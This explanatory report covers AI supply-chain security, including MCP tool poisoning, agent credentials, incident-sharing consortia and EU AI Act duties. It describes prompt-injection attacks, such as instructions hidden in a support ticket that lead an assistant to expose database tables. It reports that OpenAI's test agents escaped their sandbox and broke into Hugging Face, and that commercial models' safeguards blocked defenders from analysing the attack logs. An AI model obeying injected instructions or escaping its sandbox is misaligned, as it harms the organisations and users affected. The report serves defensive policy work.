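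Tool poisoning is one of the seven new threats. The model chooses a tool by reading its description, so an attacker who can change the description may be able to change what the model does. A user might see only the tool's harmless name. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that the server retrieves, or give a malicious server a name very similar to a trusted server's.

The real incidents in the paper have more mixed causes. In May 2025, a new product from Asana, which makes work management software, may have mixed data between up to 1,000 organisations because of an old kind of flaw in how it separated customers. Researchers also showed that instructions hidden in a support ticket could lead a programming assistant to expose private database tables. The attack depended on the model following the ticket's instructions, but also on a server with far more access than it needed.

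CoSAI gives most of the work to companies that build or use MCP servers. Builders must sign their code and list its components, which applies the idea behind model signing to tools. Companies that deploy a server must check the signature, keep a list of approved servers and log what the agent does. Servers that can run commands or open files should always run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits any damage.

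Anthropic helped write this advice. One of its employees was among the three editors, alongside people from Google and NVIDIA, and Jason Clinton, who defended Anthropic's protection of model weights against Habryka's criticism, was a contributor. Anthropic's knowledge of MCP probably made the advice more practical, but as the protocol's creator, it was also helping to decide how much of the work should fall on everyone else. However, CoSAI included improvements to the protocol in the paper's scope, and the contributors came from many other companies, including Amazon, IBM and PayPal.

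Part of the guidance was soon out of date. CoSAI based it on the 2025 versions of MCP and described each connection as a continuous session, but the maintainers removed these sessions from the protocol in July 2026. By mid-2026, CoSAI was preparing a second version. Companies still using the first should check its advice on sessions against the current protocol.

### Who should fix a flaw in a protocol

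In April 2026, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the security company OX Security, started a public dispute over who is responsible for MCP's security. OX had studied how applications start local servers, which the official MCP code does by running a command from the application's settings. If the application lets outsiders influence those settings, they may be able to run their own commands on its computer.

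OX showed that this was a practical problem by running commands on six live services. It also sent more than 30 private reports to affected projects. OX wanted Anthropic to change the official development kits to start only approved programs. OX believed this one change would have protected every application built on them.

Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", as Tom's Hardware also reported. According to OX, Anthropic considered the design a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking what users put into it.

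The Model Context Protocol security policy takes a similar position. The maintainers don't treat a local server's ability to run code as a vulnerability, because the user chose to run the server. They add that the local connection "is not a sandbox", and that companies wanting to run a server with fewer privileges must isolate it themselves. The maintainers remain responsible for flaws in the specification or the official kits, including any that let an attacker escape a sandbox.

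The policy deals mainly with attacks between a host and a server, so it doesn't fully address OX's concern. OX was worried that a stranger could reach the settings through a badly built application and run a command the user never chose to run.

OX's best argument is that fixing each application separately is slow. When OX published its table of ten affected products, it marked only three as patched. Developers who use an official kit may also reasonably assume that its defaults are safe, and many will never read the security policy.

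The maintainers' best argument is that this function exists to start programs. Any list of approved programs would block some legitimate servers, and it might not stop a determined attacker. OX itself got around such a list in at least one of the products it broke into. A list in the official kits would probably have made attacks harder without ending them.

OX also has a commercial interest in the flaw, because it added protection against it to its own products. Its headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers describe how widely people use the code, not how many systems an attacker could take over. But Anthropic had an interest too, because accepting the flaw as its own would have made it responsible for a difficult repair that affected many other companies.

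According to a press report reposted on longform.social, the maintainers of projects at AWS, NVIDIA and elsewhere either considered the behaviour intended, as Anthropic did, or declined to change it because other safeguards reduced the risk.

CoSAI's responsibility framework, published a month later, would probably place the duty on the application developer, who is accountable for plug-ins and data connections. None of the framework's eight roles fits the maintainers of a shared protocol. OX addressed its demands to Anthropic, even though MCP had belonged to the Linux Foundation for four months and the protocol's maintainers made the technical decisions. A customer whose system was broken into would have a contract with the application developer, but most likely not with the people who wrote the protocol.

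The fairest division is probably for the maintainers to provide safe defaults and clear warnings, and for application developers to take responsibility for overriding them. The Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group, which anyone can join, still includes the isolation of local servers among its topics and works with CoSAI on security advice.

### Who issues and revokes an agent's credentials

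OAuth can show that a request has valid permission, but a company also needs to know which agent sent it. CoSAI gives the example of an agent that uses a human engineer's login to make unauthorised changes to a company's systems. The logs would attribute the changes to the engineer. In April 2026, CoSAI wrote that most MCP deployments had no way to trace authorisation through the whole chain of agents, servers and tools.

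CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes giving every agent its own identity. CoSAI calls this identity "short-lived" in one place and "persistent" in another. The most sensible reading is that the agent keeps one identity throughout its life, while each running copy gets credentials that soon expire.

The company that deploys the agent issues these credentials through the identity systems it already uses for staff and software. CoSAI advises against building a separate system only for agents. Lyft, for example, would decide what its assistant may do, and AWS might run the system that issues the credentials. CoSAI's later responsibility framework divides responsibility in a similar way.

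An agent has some rights of its own and borrows others from the person it is working for. CoSAI wants the token for borrowed rights to name both the agent and the person, so that a log can show that the assistant opened a record on behalf of a particular driver. If the agent passes part of the task to a second agent, the second should receive the same rights or fewer, and never more than the person had.

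CoSAI illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. It can read invoices and purchase orders but can make payments by itself only within strict limits. In a sample rule, the payment must be no more than 5,000, the supplier must be on an approved list, and a risk score must be below 70. If the company's monitoring detects a sudden rise in payments to a new supplier, the security team can revoke the agent's credentials, narrow them, or require a person to approve every payment.

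Even a well-designed rule can miss harm that builds up over several actions. A dishonest supplier on the approved list might trick the agent into making twenty payments of 4,900, which would cost the company 98,000 without any payment exceeding the limit. Ian Molloy of IBM, who co-leads the workstream, says more generally in WBOC's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful".

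Revocation can also be automatic. A company may require an agent to present a signed manifest of its model, which the system compares with the model actually running. A mismatch blocks the agent from taking high-impact actions and triggers revocation. Without this check, an attacker who replaced the model would inherit all of the agent's permissions. A company that runs its own model could run the check with the same signing methods that developers use to publish models. Lyft couldn't do it alone because it has no access to the copy of Claude on Bedrock. It would need AWS or Anthropic to vouch for the model.

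When a company revokes an agent's rights, CoSAI wants every right the agent passed on to end too. Inside one company, a central service can announce the change to all the other services. This is much harder when the agents belong to different companies, because a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date won't detect that someone else has revoked it. CoSAI therefore recommends that passed-on rights last only seconds or minutes. If a token lasts five minutes, a supplier that misses the announcement will still stop accepting it within five minutes. If it lasts a month, the company might have to contact each supplier individually.

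## Reporting flaws and handling incidents across companies

A company that revokes a stolen credential protects itself, but the thief may already be using the same method on someone else. Other companies can prepare only if somebody warns them. The breached company may also have to notify a government, and it still has to stop the attack and repair the damage.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), people often treat these jobs as interchangeable and then design systems that suit none of them. The Forum separates them as follows:

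| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | All the time | After an incident that meets set criteria | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who communicates | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | A company to an authority | The affected company with anyone whose help it needs |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

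Suppose someone found a jailbreak that made Lyft's assistant reveal drivers' records. Anthropic would be sharing information if it warned Google about the jailbreak. Lyft would be reporting an incident if it told a privacy regulator about the leak, and responding to the incident if it disconnected the assistant from the database.

The Forum warns against requiring a company to file an official report because it told its peers about a weakness. The company's lawyers might then advise it to keep quiet. This is a real risk, though the Forum's members also benefit from keeping as much as possible voluntary. The best solution is probably to base the legal duty to report on what happened, rather than on whom the company has told. A company then couldn't avoid reporting a serious incident by telling only its competitors, and sharing a minor one with them wouldn't oblige it to file a report.

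### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most capable models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks. Information about threats covers attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who the attackers are and how they work. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

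Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers. Under the agreement, members can also exchange material that would be too dangerous to publish.

AI companies that share security information with each other must avoid breaking antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may coordinate. Suppose Anthropic told Google that an unreleased model was unexpectedly good at finding software flaws. Google could strengthen its defences, but it would also learn how far along a rival's product was. If both companies then postponed their releases, a regulator might suspect them of agreeing not to compete.

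The Forum limits this risk by restricting what members share and how they use it. The information must fall into one of the three categories, and members may use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. Google could use Claude jailbreaks to test Gemini's safeguards or to create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to advertise Claude's weaknesses. The Forum also has legal and technical systems for keeping exchanges confidential and protecting members' intellectual property, but it has published few details of how they work.

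Restrictions on how companies use shared information are hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned how a rival's model fails can't forget it when designing the next product. Limiting the exchange to narrow categories of information is probably the better safeguard, since it keeps out prices, customers and most product plans.

These measures haven't removed the legal uncertainty. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He thought guidance would be especially valuable on adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's without permission. Developers might want to tell each other which customers they suspect, but if several then refused to serve the same customer,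 it could look like a boycott.

### A year of sharing without numbers

The Frontier Model Forum reported on its first year in February 2026. According to its *Progress Update*, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which had helped them make their models safer. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

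The agreement seems to be more than a statement of good intentions. A company wouldn't normally give its competitors a collection of jailbreaks that work on its own product. The members' lawyers must have approved at least some exchanges.

But the Forum didn't say how many items members shared, and outsiders can't tell whether one company supplied nearly all of them. It is also unclear how quickly a warning reaches the other members, which matters a great deal if attackers are already using the jailbreak. The Forum didn't name any attack that a warning had stopped.

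The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish statistics that would be of little use to an attacker, such as the number of warnings, the typical time before every member received one, and how many led a member to change something.

The Forum plans a pilot with non-member companies, beginning with other developers of frontier models, but in May it still described this as future work. Lyft would be unlikely to qualify for the pilot. Lyft could benefit indirectly if Amazon learned of a jailbreak through the Forum and AWS improved its filters, but it might never know that its assistant had been vulnerable.

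### A stolen cloud key under CoSAI's incident framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) wrote its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) for the security teams that respond to attacks. It covers preparation, detection, containment and recovery, and includes six sample playbooks in a format that software can partly run automatically.

One playbook covers stolen cloud credentials, a scenario similar to the 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One, which CoSAI uses as a case study. A former AWS employee exploited a badly configured firewall to get temporary credentials, then copied data on more than 106 million people. The bank had logs of the activity but learned of the breach from an outsider.

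A thief could also use such credentials to run a model and leave the customer with the bill. If someone found a Lyft key in a public code repository and used it to run Claude on Bedrock, Lyft would have to adapt the playbook, which was written for data theft.

| Step | CoSAI's playbook | The same step for Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Look for unusual cloud activity | Look for unusual use of Claude |
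| Cut access | Isolate the machine and disable its keys | Disable the stolen key |
| Alert | Tell the cloud security team | Tell Lyft's security team |
| Limit permissions | Remove access the machine didn't need | Restrict which models each key can run |
| Investigate | Check what data the thief copied | Check what the thief asked Claude to do |
| Notify | Tell regulators and affected customers | Tell AWS and Anthropic too |

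CoSAI makes the customer's side responsible for detection. It recommends recording who made each request, which model they used and how many tokens, or pieces of text, the request consumed. Customers usually pay by the token. A tenfold rise in Lyft's daily use would be easy to spot. A careful thief who added only 5% might go unnoticed for months, unless Lyft also checked for requests from unfamiliar places or for models it never uses.

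AWS might notice first if the thief asked for something harmful, because its classifiers check traffic on Bedrock. AWS emails customers about likely violations. Anthropic would have difficulty detecting the theft because it doesn't receive prompts from Bedrock.

Lyft should cut off the thief, since it controls its own keys. AWS could suspend the whole account, but that might also shut down the assistant that drivers rely on. CoSAI advises teams to copy evidence before containing an attack. Here, Lyft could safely disable the key first, since that wouldn't erase its logs, and any delay would add to the bill.

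The investigation depends on whether anybody kept the prompts. AWS keeps them for up to 30 days for the newest Claude models, but for older ones Lyft might have the only copy, provided it had turned on logging. Without the prompts, Lyft would know how much the thief had spent but not whether they had been writing malware.

The playbook has no step for notifying the cloud provider or the model developer. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI advises companies to agree on rules for communicating with model vendors and to disclose AI vulnerabilities to them. But a stolen key isn't a flaw in Claude, so Lyft could follow this advice and still not contact Anthropic. Anthropic would want to know, because the attacker might also have an account on its own service.

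CoSAI also groups base model developers and the companies that host their models as "providers". This is too broad for Lyft, which needs to know whether to call AWS or Anthropic when something goes wrong. CoSAI says contracts must define each company's role in an incident, so Lyft should settle this with AWS beforehand. The quarterly practice exercises CoSAI recommends would be a good way to test whether the contact details work. The playbook also doesn't specify who pays for the thief's use of Claude.

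### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model hub Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an unreleased research model did most of this while trying to solve its test. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

| Date in July 2026 | Who told whom |
|---|---|
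| 6 | OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw its agents had exploited in JFrog's program |
| 16 | Hugging Face told the public about the break-in, having also reported it to law enforcement |
| 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably involved |
| 21 | OpenAI told the public |

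OpenAI was right to warn JFrog, whose other customers used the same program. But OpenAI resumed its hacking tests the next day, and on 8 July its agents reached the internet through a different flaw. The warning was about a weakness in one product, so it couldn't have prepared Hugging Face for an attack by OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the managers in charge of incident response didn't realise how significant it was that the agents were communicating with each other. An agreement to share warnings with other developers wouldn't have solved this problem, because OpenAI hadn't recognised these signs as warnings.

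When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which model or whose. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it apologised to users and advised them to replace their access tokens. According to Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI's account is consistent with that.

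#### Three days to connect the evidence

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but neither company yet realised they were investigating the same events. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

That server name might have settled the matter sooner. If Hugging Face had it by 17 July and had sent it to OpenAI, or to an exchange that OpenAI monitored, somebody could have recognised it immediately. The break-in was already over, but OpenAI might have stopped its tests before 19 July, when agents in another test attacked OpenAI's own systems.

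The Forum advises governments to set reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for also sending a short, incomplete notice early. Hugging Face published its announcement before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI could then compare the announcement with its own evidence. The two approaches are compatible if the first notice doesn't have to explain the cause.

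#### Whether a consortium helped

No consortium seems to have taken part in the response. OpenAI names JFrog, Hugging Face, the security company CrowdStrike, and two research groups that reviewed the agents' behaviour, METR and Redwood Research. It doesn't mention the Frontier Model Forum or CoSAI, although it belongs to both. It also doesn't mention notifying a government authority. As of September, the Forum's *Publications* page listed nothing about the incident.

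OpenAI may have warned the Forum's other members privately. The incident would fit the agreement well, because the capabilities of concern include cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Anthropic and Google run similar tests and could have checked their own systems after a warning. But the agreement couldn't have connected OpenAI with its victim, because Hugging Face isn't a member.

The companies notified each other without a consortium, partly because Hugging Face made its announcement quickly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A victim that expected to sue might be less forgiving and less willing to exchange evidence.

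OpenAI has since decided to define which behaviour its staff must escalate, who can stop a test, and who decides whether to notify affected companies. These changes are sensible because the worst delays occurred inside OpenAI. Its published plan for handling such incidents doesn't require it to warn other developers.

#### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face had another problem that neither the Forum's agreement nor CoSAI's playbook would have solved. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

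Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. This worked, and also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

This is good advice for a company with the staff and computers to follow it. Smaller companies would benefit more if developers could quickly approve an investigator's access. Meserole cites programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that give trusted defenders access to advanced hacking abilities. The programmes would help most if a company could join before an attack, or if the developer had staff who could verify a victim over a weekend. In CoSAI's terms, the model developer would be accountable for the filters, but somebody would still need to be responsible for making emergency exceptions.

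### The proposed American centre for AI threats

Many industries already have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), where companies warn each other about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan asked for it to be set up by the national cyber director's office in the White House, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

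The AI information-sharing centre doesn't seem to have opened. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, described its development as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

Some of the people a new centre would serve doubt that it is necessary. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, argued for using existing ISACs in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. IT-ISAC and Meserole's organisation both run existing channels, so they have an interest in this answer. But they are probably right that a bank's security team would prefer one source of warnings to two. The best argument for a new centre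 is that companies like Hugging Face could join it without being frontier developers, though an existing ISAC might also admit them.

Other groups have started to fill the gap. A separate organisation took the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, according to AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). A company invited to join "the AI-ISAC" should therefore check which organisation is meant. Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to NVIDIA, announced plans in August 2026 for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. NVIDIA doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the exchange could reach companies that the Forum's agreement excludes.

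The US government has overlapping efforts. CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerability information, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). But Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found that CISA had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. This is odd because CISA wrote the playbook and already works with many of the companies involved.

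In November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters. A company could easily report an attack to the wrong organization, or to nobody, because there are so many possible recipients.

### The law that protects companies that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It also exempts certain exchanges between competitors from antitrust law. The Forum's members can write confidentiality rules into their agreement, but a private contract can't give them this exemption.

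The act probably covers some of the Forum's exchanges better than others. Details of an attempt to steal model weights resemble the threat data Congress had in mind in 2015, but a warning that an unreleased model can help design a biological weapon is not obviously about a cyber threat. This may be one reason Meserole asked for guidance even while the act was in force.

Congress has kept the act in force through short extensions. The think tank FDD (2026) describes one that lasted until 30 January 2026 and a House proposal to continue the protections until 30 September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December.

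Business groups want Congress to renew the cyber threat-sharing law for ten years as part of the annual defence bill, which almost always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities are among the industries asking for protection until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, chair of the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

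If the act lapses, companies could still share threat data, but their lawyers would have more reason to review each exchange first. That review might delay a warning by days when the warning is useful only for hours. A company could reduce the delay by deciding in advance which technical details, such as the address of an attacking server, its security staff may send without legal review.

The government's new forum for essential services doesn't fully solve this problem. CISA set up ANCHOR-CI in the summer of 2026 to expand information sharing, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). But its founding documents omit the liability protections of the council it replaced, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains. Executives valued those protections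 for letting them discuss incidents as a group without worrying about antitrust law or regulators.

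## Moving from voluntary guidance to formal standards and law

A consortium's voluntary guidance can become binding in several ways. Companies can write it into contracts, standards bodies can adopt it, lawmakers can refer to it in legislation, and governments can require their suppliers to follow it. Courts can also use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

### How guidance comes to bind

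Adoption by a standards body works best for technical formats. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing a program's components, became an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962, in 2021. OpenSSF's format for signing models could plausibly follow. CoSAI's responsibility framework is less likely to, because CoSAI published it outside the standards track. Still, CoSAI matched each of the framework's eight roles to a term in ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, and suggests using the framework to meet ISO/IEC 42001's clause on assigning roles. If a company does so, an auditor might check CoSAI's division of duties as part of a certification, though the company could have used any other sensible division.

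Lawmakers can refer to private guidance directly. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably follows one of several named frameworks. These include documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, and the controls of the Center for Internet Security, a private nonprofit.

Government purchasing turns guidance into requirements less directly. American federal agencies must use NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and they buy cloud services through FedRAMP, an approval programme based on the same catalogue. NIST can't order AWS to adopt those controls, but AWS has to meet them if it wants federal customers.

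Courts are the least predictable route from guidance to law. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same logic, a company that ignored an inexpensive safeguard in CoSAI's guidance would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. A company that followed the guidance could still lose if the court thought the guidance too lax, so lenient guidance that suppliers write for themselves may not protect them.

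### Who becomes the provider under the EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties belong to the provider, which in the Act means the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Owning the machines that run the system does not make a company its provider. A company that only uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

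Lyft's assistant answers support questions, so it probably isn't high-risk. But if a European taxi company bought a finished support chatbot and used it to decide which drivers to dismiss, that use would be on the Act's high-risk list. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the taxi company would become the provider because it had changed the system's purpose. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

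The chatbot's vendor would then stop being the provider of that system but would have to help the taxi company comply. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

The vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its standard terms might be enough, and a cautious vendor has good reason to add one. Buyers should check for that sentence before putting a product to a new use.

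#### What other suppliers owe

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A managed platform like Bedrock seems to qualify as a service, so a company that built a high-risk system on it would need such an agreement with AWS.

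The EU leaves most of the terms to the parties, although its AI Office may publish voluntary template clauses. The help must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which consortia could influence. A buyer could cite CoSAI's list of minimum evidence to argue that model cards and red-team results are now normal requests. Anthropic or AWS could dispute this, but doing so would be awkward because both sponsor CoSAI.

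Free, open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement requirement, unless they are general-purpose models. The maintainers of MCP would therefore not need a written agreement with an application developer, even if a flaw in their code affected a high-risk system.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the EU AI Act suggest. A cloud company that only rents out machines, for example, fits none of the four roles in Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026): foundation model provider, fine-tuner, integrator and deployer.

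### What model developers owe

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models like Claude. These rules have applied since August 2025, whether or not anyone uses the model for something high-risk.

Article 53 requires the developer to give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, those companies must receive enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. If Lyft offered its assistant in Europe, Anthropic would have to give Lyft this information. A known weakness to prompt injection is arguably a limitation, so the Act supports CoSAI's view that developers should disclose such weaknesses. The developer may still protect its trade secrets, so how much detail a customer can demand is open to dispute.

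Developers of open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless their models pose a "systemic risk". The EU presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which includes the most capable ones.

A company that fine-tunes a model takes on the developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models. The Commission's rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. CoSAI's framework likewise usually keeps the original developer accountable.

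#### Protecting the model and its machines

Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for systemic-risk models, including adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, which explains the article, extends this protection to the model's whole life cycle and mentions servers as well as weights.

The legal duty belongs to the model developer even if it rents the machines, so Anthropic can pay AWS to guard a data centre but can't transfer the duty to AWS. This rule is sensible for a regulator because it can question one company, whatever contracts lie behind the model. The rule is harder on the developer, because Anthropic can't enter the AWS account that holds Claude.

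AWS also has legal duties under a separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which requires cloud companies to manage security risks to their networks and systems. The directive has no specific rules on model weights.

#### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, to help developers show they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Developers that sign must name the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and then choose safeguards that would stop them.

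The recommended safeguards include a register of every device and location that stores the weights, limits on who can physically enter data centres, and inspections for unauthorised devices. The Code also recommends confidential computing, which the Frontier Model Forum's brief left out, although several of the Forum's members later signed the Code. Signatories may use other measures that work equally well.

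The Code also recommends background checks on employees and contractors who have access to the weights or could reasonably obtain it. This comes closer than Anthropic's policy to answering Habryka's question about data centre staff. The recommendation might well cover an AWS technician who could reach a server running Claude, even though the technician works for Anthropic's contractor rather than Anthropic.

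Models are exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one they could download.

Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it is still bound by the AI Act and must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying.

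Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed as developers of their own models. Amazon is therefore committed to protecting its own Nova models but not Anthropic's Claude, even if both run in the same data center.

Signing also doesn't prove that a company complies. Only a European harmonised standard, which is written at the Commission's request to support a law, can create a "presumption of conformity", meaning that a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. EU lawmakers describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" for this reason, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces their reasoning for the July 2026 amendments. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's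 researchers keep up to date.

### The late European standards

In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. They have missed two deadlines.

| When the target was set | Target for the standards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | April 2025 | Missed |
| June 2025 | August 2025 | Missed |
| October 2025 | End of 2026 | One standard published by October 2026 |

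The second deadline was unrealistic when the Commission set it. Two months earlier, Kroet (2025) had reported on Euronews that CEN and CENELEC expected to need until 2026. The only finished standard covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. The others, including the one on cybersecurity, were still in development in October.

After a standard is published, the European Commission checks the text against the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on standards. The presumption of conformity begins only when the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. Until then, companies have to rely on tools such as the Cloud Security Alliance's mapping of its controls to the Act. This mapping has no legal force.

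Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement within one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. The Act also contains requirements that no existing international work covered, so the committee couldn't simply adopt an ISO standard. In a post for the AI Standards Hub, Smith describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part. CoSAI needed about a year for its framework, but it had nine listed contributors and no law to interpret.

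In October 2025, the standards bodies took what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN and CENELEC (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups for final comments. The drafts would still go out for public consultation, but if the result was positive, the bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version.

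This probably saved months, but it weakens one of the main arguments for formal standards, that many parties have examined and approved the text. A small hospital association that objects to a clause might now have to wait for a second edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. CoSAI's public mailing lists are fairly transparent by comparison, though its documents have much less legal weight.

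#### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing. Lawmakers also cited late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, and concluded that keeping the old date would raise companies' costs too much. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

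| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so the taxi company in the example won't take on a provider's duties until December 2027. The duties of model developers under Articles 53 and 55 weren't postponed, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

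Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Companies that build on someone else's model may have trouble applying this. If the model's developer retires it and the application has to switch to a new one, a regulator could see that as a significant change, even if the application's own code stays the same.

#### A possible opening for consortia

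In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard, in any field, from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal would allow wider use of outside technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute when the need is urgent or highly specialised.

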